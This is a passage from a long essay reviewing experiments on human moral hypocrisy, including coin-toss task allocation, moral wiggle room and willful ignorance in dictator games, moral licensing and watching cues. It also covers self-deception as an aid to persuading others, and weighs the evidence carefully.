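Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, studied 61 people who could earn more money by giving a stranger more electric shocks. At least a week later, the same people judged how blameworthy such choices were. Those who most strongly blamed choices they would make themselves had felt more guilt and conflict when choosing. In a separate task, they were less willing than other participants to exert effort for a stranger, but about as willing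 to exert it for themselves. People who held principles only for show would have little reason to feel guilty, so this pattern looks more like weak commitment than none. However, the evidence is correlational and the guilt was self-reported.

### Sie's objection

Sie questions whether taking the better task is wrong. Suppose two people kneel to help someone pick up spilled groceries, and both notice an expensive-looking bracelet at the same moment. If one grabs it, they ignore the other's equal claim. But if one person arrives first and sees the bracelet alone, Sie thinks they have no obligation to share their luck with whoever arrives next. A student who assigns the tasks without seeing the other participant may be more like the person who arrived first.

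On this view, participants accept equal chances as the moral standard largely because the experimenters suggest it. Sie concludes that people care so much about morality that calling a principle moral changes what some of them do and leads others to deceive themselves. In the third mirror study, where the experimenters made no such suggestion, she would say that the mirror may have helped people see that the equal-chance principle did not really apply. The study can't distinguish this explanation from Batson's, because someone who has just realised that they are allowed to take the task will give the same answer as someone who has just invented an excuse.

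Study 1 of 1997 is a problem for Sie's argument, because only one participant called it moral to take the better task even though the experimenters had not mentioned fairness before the choice. She can reply that participants were describing an ideal and not an obligation, just as someone might agree that it would be better to give more to charity without feeling they had done wrong. The ratings in these experiments don't show which the participants meant, since a low score for morality could mean either "wrong" or "not especially good".

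The people who flipped the coin, lost and took the better task anyway are harder to defend. If they thought they were entitled to it, they could have taken it without flipping. Instead, they adopted a fair procedure and then ignored its result. Sie's explanation is that such people care enough about morality to deceive themselves. That may be true, but a person can want to think of herself as fair without wanting the other person to have a fair chance, and only the second desire protects the other person when no one is watching.

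### Judging one's own unfairness

Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno of Northeastern University compared how people judge the same unfair act in themselves and in others. Participants could divide an easy task and a tedious one as they liked, or leave it to a random procedure. Valdesolo and DeSteno reported in 2007 that about 88% took the easy task, and that they judged this more mildly than the same act by a stranger. Participants were just as lenient towards strangers in their own group, even when the group was based on a trivial similarity.

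According to Begley's *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, 87 of 94 people in a second experiment took the easy task. On average, they rated the fairness of their choice at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 3.1 for someone else who did the same. Valdesolo and DeSteno then had people remember seven digits while they judged, a *cognitive load* that leaves less attention for reasoning. Northeastern University (2008) reported that people under load judged themselves as harshly as they judged others. The researchers concluded that people's first reaction is to condemn unfairness whoever is responsible, and that excusing oneself takes thought.

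If so, skill at moral reasoning could make hypocrisy easier. Eric Schwitzgebel, who studied the conduct of ethics professors, suspects in *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (2008) that moral reflection sometimes improves behaviour and sometimes only helps people rationalise what they have done. He is unsure which effect is stronger.

Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated Valdesolo and DeSteno's 2007 experiment online with 610 Americans and did not reproduce its findings. The original had only 76 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*. In the replication, after the researchers excluded people who had chosen the harder task, participants generally thought that members of the other group had acted about as fairly as they had.

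The effect of cognitive load seems to depend on mood. In the first study of *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025), 150 Chinese students rated how acceptable it would be for them or someone else to commit various wrongs. The average gap in their own favour was 0.50 points without cognitive load and 0.03 with it. Among students in a second study who first looked at disturbing pictures, load increased the gap from 0.99 to 1.24.

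A third study used a version of Batson's experiment with a rigged draw that always gave participants the worse task, so anyone who took the better task had overruled the draw. Fewer people did this under cognitive load, but again only if they had not seen the disturbing pictures. If load simply revealed an honest first reaction, it should have had this effect in both moods.

### Motives and how they evolved

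In the larger studies, about two in five of those who lost a private toss broke the fair procedure they had just chosen, and because the coin was labelled, they are unlikely to have misunderstood the result. The other three in five gave up the better task, even in the online studies, where they flipped their own coin and nobody could see it. A Machiavellian agent would have reported a win, which would have looked just as fair and saved fifteen minutes of arithmetic. Batson found little evidence of moral integrity partly because nearly everyone in his small samples took the better task. The larger samples suggest a mixture of committed people, weakly committed people and people who care only about appearances, although we cannot tell from a single small choice who belongs to which group.

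These experiments do not show where moral hypocrisy comes from, however common it is. People might inherit a tendency to manage their reputations, learn it from parents who praise them for seeming fair, or discover for themselves that small deceptions go unpunished. Any of these could lead to the same choice in private. The researchers have suggested explanations, but their experiments did not test them. Batson told Begley that people "have learned that it pays to seem moral". Valdesolo and DeSteno speculated instead, according to Live Science's *Why We're All Moral Hypocrites*, that evolution favoured team players and so gave people an instinct for fairness.

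Batson's experiments offer no evidence on premise 5, that agents gain more than they lose by being selectively moral. To study selection, researchers would need to compare how agents with different motives fare over many encounters, including what happens to those who get caught. The participants who cheated in Batson's experiments faced no consequences from being caught, because the person they cheated did not exist and nobody later chose partners based on what they had done.

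## Moral wiggle room and the effect of being observed

The students who cheated in Batson's coin experiments had to ignore a result they had just seen. In ordinary life, people can often be selfish without breaking a rule so plainly, because nobody is sure how their choice will affect others. *Moral wiggle room* means features of a situation, such as this uncertainty, that let a person act selfishly without seeming selfish. If people become less generous whenever they have it, then much of their generosity depends on appearances, though they may care how they appear to themselves as well as to others.

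### The dictator game with a hidden payoff

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides some money between herself and a receiver who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it. Yet *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009) notes that 20 to 30% of dictators typically give away exactly half. Many economists took such results as evidence that people want fair outcomes.

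Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* by letting dictators avoid finding out which outcome was fair. The dictators chose between options A and B, which had two possible sets of payoffs.

| Option | Conflicting interests (dictator / receiver) | Aligned interests (dictator / receiver) |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

In the baseline game, dictators knew they could give up $1 to gain the receiver $4. In the hidden-information game, they knew that option A would pay them $6 and option B would pay them $5, but not which of two equally likely sets of payoffs applied to the receiver. They could find out for free by clicking a button, and the receiver would not learn whether they had clicked.

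Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 74% of dictators chose the fair option in the baseline game. In the hidden-information game, 44% never clicked the button that would have revealed the recipient's payoff, and only 37% chose fairly when interests did conflict. In those cases, all the dictators who hadn't clicked took the $6, and three quarters of those who had clicked chose the fair option, which paid them a dollar less.

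The button was free, but a fair-minded dictator could expect to lose money by clicking it. If she clicks and then chooses fairly, she gets $5 or $6 with equal probability, and the receiver always gets $5. If she takes option A without clicking, she gets $6 and the receiver gets $3 on average. Clicking therefore costs her 50 cents on average and gives the receiver $2 more, the same four-to-one rate that three quarters of dictators accepted in the baseline. As Spiekermann points out, if people would choose fairly once they knew, and cared only about how the money was divided, they would always click.

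Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, "either to themselves or others." Spiekermann and Arne Weiss proposed another possibility, that some people may sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know that someone will otherwise lose. These people would be following a lenient rule, not pretending to follow a strict one. But they can remove the uncertainty with one click, and Spiekermann thinks people have a duty to find out the relevant facts when doing so is easy. Someone who stays uncertain so that the lenient rule will apply is not very different from someone looking for an excuse.

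### Replications

Clicking a button takes a little time and effort, and people tend to judge harmful omissions less severely than harmful acts. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment that shares the original paper's title, removed these differences by having dictators open one of two paper folders, labelled to reveal or not to reveal the receiver's payoffs. They also made the experiment double-blind, so neither the receivers nor the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. Fifty-three percent of the dictators chose the folder that kept the payoffs hidden. When interests conflicted, fair choices fell from 78% in the baseline to 22%. There were only 54 students, half of them receivers, so the 78% and 22% figures are each based on about nine people.

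The original comparison was also small, with 35 dictators. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, in which 213 people in Pittsburgh chose between money for themselves and money for a children's hospital. Each participant made decisions both with the hospital's payoffs visible and with them hidden unless the participant clicked a button. Selfish choices rose from 17% when the payoffs were visible to 55% when they were hidden. Since the same people decided under both conditions, many who chose selfishly when they could avoid knowing the hospital's payoffs must have been willing to give when they knew them.

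Ahumada and colleagues also tested whether people who avoided information used other excuses, such as exaggerating the risk that a donation would come to nothing or believing the worst of a partner before taking the partner's money. They found that selfish people tended to be selfish across tasks, but someone who used an excuse in one task was no more likely to use one in another. So excuse-seeking may depend more on the situation than on the person. Ahumada and colleagues note that people may also feel they can use only so many excuses in front of the same experimenter.

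*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews how the design of the game affects the results. Across 14 published studies, 45% of 3,332 participants stayed ignorant, almost exactly the original figure, but the share in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%. Fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose explicitly between knowing and not knowing, and fewer still when the game revealed the payoffs unless they opted out. In one recent experiment, moving the decision about information to a separate screen substantially reduced ignorance, although an earlier comparison found almost no difference. Small changes in wording had large effects in pilot studies, and some experiments, including ones in Norway, found no use of wiggle room at all. We can be confident that many people avoid information in this game, but the 45% figure may not apply in other settings.

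### Excuses, indifference and inattention

*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Linh Vu and her colleagues, combines the results of 22 studies covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Across these studies, 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, Vu and Margarita Leib report that 55% of participants chose the generous option when they knew the consequences, but only 39% did when they could avoid knowing. People who asked for the information were about seven percentage points more generous than people who received it without asking.

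We can use these figures to roughly estimate who stays ignorant. Out of 100 people, 55 would be generous if told the consequences. When the information is optional, 60 people ask for it, and about 62% of them, or 37 people, are generous. If asking for information doesn't itself make people more generous, the other 18 who would have been generous are among the 40 who stayed ignorant, along with 22 who would have been selfish anyway.

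On this estimate, more than half of those who stay ignorant would take the $6 whatever happened to the receiver, so they have no use for the information and don't need an excuse. The fall in generosity comes almost entirely from the other 18 people, who would have given if they had known.

Vu and Leib argue that at least some people avoid the information to protect themselves from their own judgement. If confusion, laziness or indifference were the only cause of ignorance, they say, people who asked for the information would have been no more generous than people who received it automatically. But indifference among selfish people would be enough to produce the difference, because a larger share of those who asked would then be generous. Some of the 18 could also have overlooked the button.

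Other experiments provide better evidence that people want the excuse. Grossman and Hua cite studies in which people stayed ignorant even though it cost them money, which is hard to attribute to laziness. In other experiments, where ignorance was still the default but did not excuse a selfish choice, people readily asked for the information. Grossman and Hua still think that inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may account for a sizable portion of ignorance. The two explanations can also overlap, since Orquin, Pittarello and colleagues argue in *Willful inattention* that people sometimes pay less attention to visible information because they want to avoid it. The existing experiments do not show how many of the 18 were looking for an excuse.

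The order in which people learn the facts also affects how selfishly they act. *First Show Me the Money* (Moradi and Nesterov, 2017), a preliminary report of experiments in Berlin, found that 29% of dictators were selfish when they knew both players' payoffs, compared with 58% when the receiver's payoffs were hidden unless they asked to see them. When dictators had to decide whether to reveal the receiver's payoffs before they knew which option would pay them more, only 33% were selfish, and the share who asked to see the payoffs rose from 66% to 85%.

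Moradi and Nesterov argue that a concern for appearances can't explain this. In either version, a dictator who wanted an excuse could have refused the information, learned which option paid her more and taken it. That is a good argument against deliberate planning, but people may not look for an excuse until they see what they stand to gain. Lin and Miller similarly concluded that most people who cheated on coin tosses had probably intended to be fair until they lost. A skilled Machiavellian agent would plan ahead, so the order of information should make little difference to it.

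Sometimes people choose ignorance to be generous. Moradi and Nesterov showed dictators the receiver's payoffs but hid the dictators' own. About three in ten dictators left their own payoffs hidden, and at least four in five of those chose the option that was better for the receiver. This resembles cooperating without checking what one stands to lose, which earns trust. Grossman and Hua describe such ignorance as rare and fragile, since it often disappears after slight changes to the wording or incentives.

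### Social image and self-image

An agent's *social image* is what other people think of it, and its *self-image* is what it thinks of itself. Other people's help and trust depend only on the agent's social image, so according to the selection argument, agents will protect their social image. If an agent also needs to think well of itself, that need can restrain it when nobody is watching.

A dictator who cared only about her social image would have little reason to avoid information in the hidden-information game. She could click the button, learn that interests conflicted and take the $6 anyway, and the receiver wouldn't know she had looked. Larson and Capra suspect that some of their participants did this, because three of the five or so who discovered a conflict still chose selfishly. Avoiding the information makes more sense for someone who would find it hard to be selfish once she knew.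 Willful ignorance in this game is therefore mostly evidence of concern for self-image, unless the dictator thinks the experimenter is tracking whether she looks.

Ignorance can also protect a person's social image outside the laboratory. An executive who may one day have to testify about a supplier's working conditions has a good reason not to ask about them. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment by Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber in which ignorance shielded people from blame. A Machiavellian agent might therefore avoid information when others could later find out what it knew, but it would have no reason to avoid it if its knowledge was sure to stay secret.

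### Letting chance take the blame

Andreoni and Bernheim studied social image more directly. In their model, a dictator who gives away a share *x* of the money has a total payoff of

*U* = *F*(1 − *x*, *m*) + *t* × *G*(*x* − ½).

The function *F* increases with the money she keeps, 1 − *x*, and with her social image, *m*. The function *G* is highest when the split is equal, and *t* is how much she cares about fairness. Observers cannot see *t*, so they estimate it from what she gives, and that estimate determines *m*. If observers could see *t*, everyone in the model would give less than half, because near an equal split a little more money is worth more than a little more fairness. When observers have to guess, many people give exactly half, because giving slightly less would make them look much less fair-minded than those who gave half. This fits the results of real dictator games, in which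 many people give half but few give slightly less.

To test the model, Andreoni and Bernheim had pairs of students at the University of Wisconsin divide $20. At the end, everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and how much each receiver got. But sometimes a random draw replaced the dictator's choice with a split of $1 and $19, with either player equally likely to get the $1. Observers could not tell whether such a split came from the dictator or from chance.

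When chance never intervened, 69% of the 29 dictators in this condition split the money equally, 17% kept everything and one person (3%) gave $1. When chance intervened three times in four, 48% of those who were free to choose gave exactly $1, and only 34% split the money equally. Dictators could have kept all $20 if they wanted money or given $10 if they wanted fairness, but giving $1 was attractive because it looked like bad luck. Given these figures, an observer who saw a receiver get $1 should have thought it about 76% likely that chance was responsible.

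In another condition, chance could leave the receiver with nothing, and selfish dictators then gave nothing instead of $1. People evidently worked out what observers would be able to infer and acted accordingly, as a Machiavellian agent would. The third who still split the money equally may not have been committed to fairness, because chance never produced an equal split and so everyone in the room gave them full credit for it.

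When the receiver is a stranger, fewer people seem to hide their selfishness in this way. Spiekermann describes an experiment in which Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner had 701 members of the public play a dictator game through the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt*. The dictator had either 1,000 or 3,000 euros to divide. A dictator with 3,000 euros could give 500 and appear to have split 1,000 evenly. Among dictators with 3,000 euros, 7.6% gave exactly 500 when the receiver would not learn the original sum, compared with 2.6% when the receiver would.

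Some people will pay to keep a receiver from knowing there was anything to share. In 2006 Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let dictators who had $10 to divide leave the game with $9. The receiver would then get nothing and never hear about the game. About a third of the dictators took this "quiet exit", even though they could have stayed and kept all $10, or kept $9 and given the receiver $1. When the receiver would not learn about the game either way, almost nobody paid to leave.

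Andreoni and Bernheim explain quiet exit as a way for the dictator to be selfish without the receiver thinking badly of her. A concern for self-image can't easily explain it, because she knows what she has done either way. She may also dislike disappointing someone who expects a share. Neither motive would sway a Machiavellian agent, who would have kept the $10 because an anonymous receiver cannot reward or punish anyone. People who pay a dollar for the good opinion of a stranger they will never meet care about their social image for its own sake, perhaps because it usually matters in everyday life.

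### Moral licensing

If people use good deeds to build a reputation, they might relax once they have one. *Moral licensing* is the tendency to behave less morally after doing something moral. In a typical experiment, some participants first do, recall or imagine a good deed while others do something neutral, and then everyone faces the same moral choice. Psychologists have often assumed that the good deed improves people's self-image, which makes them feel entitled to a lapse.

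In their 2025 meta-analysis, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues tested this assumption against the idea that licensing depends on social image. They combined 115 experiments with a total of 21,770 participants and classified the experiments by whether anyone could see what participants did. They measured the effect with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference in average score between people who had done a good deed and a comparison group, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group), with a small correction for sample size. Zero means that the good deed made no difference. At 0.5, the average person who had done a good deed behaved less morally than about 69% of the comparison group, if scores follow a bell curve.

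The average effect was 0.65 when participants knew that others would see their responses and 0.13 when nobody observed them. Researchers are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, which inflates such averages. After correcting for this, Rotella and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.51 for observed participants and about zero for unobserved ones. An earlier analysis, *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, had corrected the overall effect to between −0.05 and 0.18, but it did not separate observed from unobserved participants.

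Despite the number of experiments, the estimate for observed participants is quite uncertain. It comes from only 11 results involving 546 people, and plausible values range from 0.00 to 0.79. The experiments also differed in other ways, so something besides observation may have caused the difference. Rotella and colleagues expected people to take more licence when it was unclear whether the second act was wrong, which would fit the idea of moral wiggle room, but they found no such pattern.

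If the result is right, people act as though a good reputation allows them some lapses in front of those who know about it. Barclay, one of the researchers, has argued that this lets people keep a good name without being fully moral all the time. However, an effect of zero among unobserved people means only that a previous good deed made no difference to how they behaved, not that they behaved well. Purely Machiavellian agents would also show no effect in private, because they would be selfish whether or not they had already done a good deed. The finding is evidence against the theory that people keep a private account of their good deeds and draw on it, but not against other ways self-image might restrain them.

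### Pictures of eyes

Some psychologists have suggested that people are so sensitive to being watched that even a picture of eyes makes them behave better. In 2005 Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler found that more people gave something in a dictator game when their computer screen displayed a stylised pair of eyes. The next year Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts reported that people in a university coffee room paid nearly three times as much into an honesty box in weeks when a picture of eyes hung above it as in weeks when a picture of flowers did.

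Two later meta-analyses of experiments on generosity, by Stefanie Northover and colleagues in 2017, found that pictures of eyes increased neither the average amount people gave nor the share of people who gave anything. In 2019, however, Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox pooled studies of antisocial behaviour such as littering and stealing, and estimated that pictures of eyes reduced the risk of it by 35%. Many of those studies took place in public, where a picture of eyes may remind people that someone really could be watching.

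An agent that behaves better in front of a picture is making a mistake, because nobody can learn from the picture what the agent did. If people often made this mistake, it would help explain why they give in anonymous experiments. The 2017 results suggest that they rarely make it, at least in decisions about giving.

### Giving when nobody can see

Most participants chose fairly in the baseline version of the hidden-information game, even though they would never meet the receiver. In Larson and Capra's double-blind experiment, about seven in nine did so. However, choosing fairly meant giving up only $1 to gain the receiver $4. Andreoni and Bernheim note that in ordinary dictator games, where each dollar given is a dollar lost, people give less under double-blind conditions and fewer split the money equally, though some still give.

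Perhaps dictators who give in private don't believe that they are anonymous. Larson and Capra told dictators that nobody would know their choices, but also asked them to sign a form with their university ID or Social Security number, stating how much they had received. This might have made a suspicious student doubt the promise. For someone who cares only about reputation, giving up $1 is worthwhile if the probability of exposure multiplied by the loss from exposure is more than $1. With a 2% chance of exposure, the loss would have to be more than $50, which seems a lot for having kept an extra dollar in an experiment. People might still follow a general rule of behaving as if others will find out, because promises of secrecy are often unreliable in everyday life. Such a rule would protect them from the damaging mistakes that threaten Hume's knave, and make them generous in private without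 any commitment.

Concern for self-image explains more of the evidence. It accounts for people who give when they know the consequences but avoid learning them when they can. Doubt about anonymity could explain the same pattern, since ignorance is also a good excuse to offer others, but it fits the results of double-blind experiments less well. Self-image also fits the finding that fewer people stay ignorant when they have to choose ignorance explicitly, because it is harder to think well of yourself after refusing to know than after not clicking to find out.

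The people most likely to be morally committed are those who ask about the consequences and then make the sacrifice. They are about 37 in every 100, on the rough estimate from the meta-analysis. They could easily have left the information hidden and taken the money with a fairly clear conscience. Some may have asked because they would have thought less of themselves otherwise, and others may have been curious and then felt trapped by what they learned. All of them gave up very little, so the experiments don't show how many of the 37 would act morally when it required a large sacrifice.

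Someone who gives in order to think well of herself is only a partly reliable partner. She acts like a committed agent when the harm is obvious and like a Machiavellian one when she can avoid looking at it. Others can improve her conduct by telling her what her choice will do to them. The same information would change a Machiavellian agent's conduct only if other people knew the agent had it.

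## Self-deception as an aid to deceiving others

Many people keep a good opinion of themselves by not looking closely at what they do. It is not obvious why people would have evolved to do this, since the help they get depends on what others think of them. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. If so, competition for a good reputation could produce people who are unaware of their own hypocrisy.

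*Self-deception* here means holding a flattering false belief, or avoiding an unflattering true one, because of a motive and not because of the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter, traditional definition, in which self-deceivers lie to themselves. They must then believe both the truth and its opposite, and carry out a plan to mislead themselves without seeing through it, which sounds impossible. The looser definition drops both requirements. A man who throws away letters from his bank and goes on believing that he is good with money can be deceiving himself without knowing his balance or planning to forget it.

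### From lying to believing

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, developed the idea into a full theory. Deception often benefits the deceiver, but liars can give themselves away. They may look nervous because they fear exposure, or stiff because they are trying to suppress their nerves. Keeping both the truth and their story in mind can also slow their speech or make them contradict themselves. Someone who believes the falsehood has nothing to fear or suppress, and only one story to remember. Listeners believe her more often, so selection favours some tendency to believe what it benefits us to have others believe.

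Von Hippel and Trivers add that people who discover a deception punish it less if the deceiver was sincere. Someone who has treated others badly can therefore keep much of her moral reputation if they think she meant well.

Against these benefits we have to set the cost of being wrong. Suppose that a successful deception is worth *B*. A conscious liar gets caught with probability *p* and then loses *L*. A self-deceived person gets caught with probability *s* and loses *K*, but her false belief also leads to bad decisions that cost her *m*. The liar expects (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* and the self-deceived person expects (1 − *s*)*B* − *sK* − *m*, so self-deception pays better when

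(*p* − *s*)*B* + *pL* − *sK* > *m*.

Let *B* be 10, *L* 20, *K* 10, *s* 0.1 and *m* 4. If liars are caught three times in ten, a liar expects to gain 1 and a self-deceived person 4. If liars are caught four times in ten, a liar expects to lose 2 and would do better to be honest, while the self-deceived person still expects to gain 4. Listeners may therefore spot lies well enough to make conscious lying worse than honesty without reducing what self-deceived people gain.

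### A mind of many parts

The psychologist Robert Kurzban agrees that being wrong can be useful in social life, but he doubts that people are really deceiving themselves. He sees the mind as a collection of specialised parts that share only some of their information. In an optical illusion, for example, someone who knows that two lines are equal may still see one as longer. If the mind works like this in general, the part that speaks for a person may lack the information that guides her actions. Kurzban has compared the speaking part to a press secretary, who can defend a government more convincingly if he doesn't know about a scandal.

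A man who leaves most of the housework to his flatmate may sincerely say that he does his share. One part of his mind may keep track well enough to make him wash up whenever the flatmate is about to lose patience, while the part that controls what he says about housework may hold only memories of the times he cleaned. Kurzban (2011) argues in *Two problems with "self-deception"* that this is not self-deception, because no part of the mind is the man's real self and no part has lied to another. On his account, the part that controls what the man says lacks some information and does its job better without it.

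The dispute is partly about words, because von Hippel and Trivers also rely on divisions within the mind, such as that between conscious and unconscious memory. But it matters for the hypocrite whether accurate information survives anywhere in the mind. In *Representations and decision rules in the theory of self-deception*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) argues that self-deception requires both an accurate representation and an inaccurate one, and that an inaccurate one alone is only a mistake. The man who washes up at the right moment to keep his flatmate has both. With only the inaccurate one, he would not understand why his flatmate moved out.

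### Experiments on persuasion

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel's *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (2017) tested Trivers's idea experimentally, four decades after he proposed it. The study examined whether people who want to persuade gather evidence selectively, convince themselves, and so convince others. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, 306 online participants wrote about a fictional man called Mark for a bonus that depended on how persuasive they were. Some had to make him likeable, some had to make him unlikeable, and the rest could give their own impression.

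Before writing an essay about a man named Mark, participants watched short videos of him and could stop after any of them. Some saw him do good things first, like returning a wallet, and then bad things, like punching a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first. Participants who had to make Mark seem likeable stopped watching sooner if they saw the good behaviour first. They also came to like him more, and other participants found their essays more convincing.

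These results fit the theory, but they also fit a more mundane explanation. A participant who has seen several good deeds has enough material for a favourable essay and may stop watching to save time. Having seen little else, she has good reason to like Mark. Regardless of what she believes, her essay may then persuade people because it leaves out unfavourable facts. She deceives herself only if she forgets that she stopped watching once she had seen what she needed.

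Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele published a stricter test in 2019. In Munich, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half learned afterward that they could earn 15 euros by convincing interviewers, face to face, that they had done well. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being among the top two in their group, and earned more on average if they reported their true belief. The average estimate was 62.0% among those who knew they would try to persuade interviewers and 57.8% among the others. The true average was 50%, so both groups were overconfident. The difference between them was barely statistically significant and depended on a single very modest participant, but a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

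To test whether confidence persuades, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave each contestant a hint about the result that was right three times in four, so contestants who had done equally well could end up more or less confident by luck. Each extra percentage point of confidence raised the interviewers' estimate of a contestant's chance by about 0.32 points. Contestants said only one sentence, which stated their chance as a percentage. Among contestants who stated the same percentage, each extra point of confidence still raised the interviewers' estimate by 0.29 points, although values from 0.03 to 0.55 are plausible. Apparently something in the contestants' voice or manner also conveyed their confidence, as Trivers would expect.

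Even taken at face value, these estimates imply a small effect. If expecting an interview raises confidence by four to six points, and each point raises the interviewer's estimate by 0.32 points, self-deception raises that estimate by only one or two percentage points. This gain could still add up over a lifetime of interviews, but even modest harm from being wrong could outweigh it.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, used essays instead of interviews. They gave 600 Americans a 30-question general-knowledge test online. Half wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had scored well and then estimated their own results, with rewards for accuracy. The others made their estimates before they knew about the essay. Those who wrote first estimated their scores 0.65 questions higher, although the two groups had done about equally well. But participants as a whole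 slightly underestimated their scores, so the essay may have brought some of them closer to the truth. Their estimates of how they ranked are better evidence of self-deception. Both groups overestimated the share of people they had beaten, by 23 percentage points among those who wrote first and 19 among the rest.

Some participants could pick ten of their answers to check. Those who had a persuasive essay to write picked answers that turned out to be right 80% of the time, compared with 67% for those who were trying to be accurate. Most of the difference arose because the accuracy group checked questions they had found hard. The persuaders' choices were about representative of the whole test, so the gap doesn't show that they were seeking good news. When Soldà and colleagues repeated this part with 100 students in a laboratory, the persuaders did choose flattering questions, on which they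 had done 12 points better than on the test as a whole.

Soldà and colleagues conclude that the extra confidence made people more persuasive, but the direct comparison is less clear. Online reviewers' guesses were about half a question higher for those who wrote first. However, the average difference between reviewers' guesses and true scores did not differ significantly between the groups, either online or in the laboratory. The researchers also expected people who chose their own feedback to have more room to deceive themselves, but they found no clear evidence that having that choice widened the gap in confidence.

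### Debaters and negotiators

The evidence so far comes from people who had just learned of a small prize. Competitive debaters care much more about persuading and have years of practice. The organisers also assign them sides at random, so differences in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare after the motion was announced. They then estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, again with rewards for accuracy. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, for example, the statement was that more than 35% of British people surveyed saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area.

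Debaters who had to support a motion thought that facts favouring it were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that teams on their side would win the same debate in other rooms. An hour of hearing the opposing arguments did not remove these gaps, and neither did raising the reward for accuracy from 5 euros to 50. Debaters whose beliefs suited their side received higher scores from the judges. That fits the theory that self-deception helps people deceive others, but debaters who could think of better arguments may have both believed them more and argued better.

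The measure closest to morality, how debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, changed least. Before the debate, their assigned side made almost no difference to the split. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that online participants rushed this question, because the effect appeared at the two in-person competitions. Still, a debater may come to believe convenient factual claims about immigration without caring any more or less about immigrants.

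In an older experiment on fairness, Linda Babcock and her colleagues (1995) had 94 people take opposite sides in a fictitious lawsuit and say what settlement would be fair. Some learned their side before reading the case materials, and others only afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues report that knowing the side in advance widened the disagreement within a pair about what was fair by about $26,000. Everyone had a side by the time they answered, so the difference must have come from how they read the evidence, not from having an interest in the outcome. An exact replication by Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner in 2019 found effects about half as large on average.

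Of the persuasion experiments, this one comes closest to moral hypocrisy. Most of the others concern intelligence, knowledge or facts about policy, and people may not deceive themselves about their own decency in the same way. Babcock's negotiators at least show that two people can read the same file and each sincerely take more than the other thinks fair.

Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the effects among debaters were about 21% of the average in earlier laboratory studies. They suggest that laboratory researchers may have picked unusually divisive topics and that journals may have preferred striking results. The bias seems real but smaller than it appeared in the early experiments.

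### What false beliefs cost

A man who overrates his strength may start a fight and lose it. Such harms limit self-deception, and the French researcher Hugo Mercier doubts that overconfidence is beneficial in the long run. Scientific American reports a study by von Hippel and others that followed nearly 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Boys who overrated their sporting ability became more popular, but those who overrated their intelligence did not. Neither kind of overconfidence predicted better mental health or performance. Popularity is the sort of benefit the theory predicts, though the correlation could have other causes.

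Self-deception can evolve despite its disadvantages. Soldà and colleagues cite a 2007 model by Aviad Heifetz and others in which an agent's beliefs about itself affect how others treat it. A slightly false belief can then help the agent more through others' reactions than it hurts the agent through bad decisions, so we have no reason to expect evolution to produce accurate beliefs.

A hypocrite needs to know which excuses other people will accept, so overrating his own fairness can hurt him, even though it may seem especially safe because it puts him in no physical danger. On the figures used earlier for an agent choosing when to skip a sacrifice, one that classified fewer than 80% of cases correctly would have done better to behave well every time. Someone who finds his own excuses convincing will tend to overestimate how convincing others find them. Self-deception therefore makes a hypocrite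 more believable but impairs some of the judgement he relies on. If Kurzban is right, the hypocrite can avoid this problem because he still knows, in another part of his mind, when to stop. None of the experiments on persuasion tested for such hidden knowledge.

### Adaptation or by-product

People might deceive themselves even if it had never helped anyone deceive others. Huang and Bargh (2011) argue that goals can steer judgement and behaviour without conscious supervision, and that self-deception may simply result from this. Someone who wants a promotion notices the reasons she deserves it and forgets the reasons she doesn't. She ends up overrating her work, but on this account her self-deception did not evolve to fool others.

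The debaters fit this account fairly well. Schwardmann and colleagues found that their bias came partly from putting more effort into arguments for their own side. If debaters then judged the motion by the arguments they had in mind, without allowing for this uneven effort, they would lean towards their own side whether or not it helped them win. Moral hypocrisy could arise similarly. A person who wants the better task looks for reasons to take it, and finds them using her general ability to find reasons.

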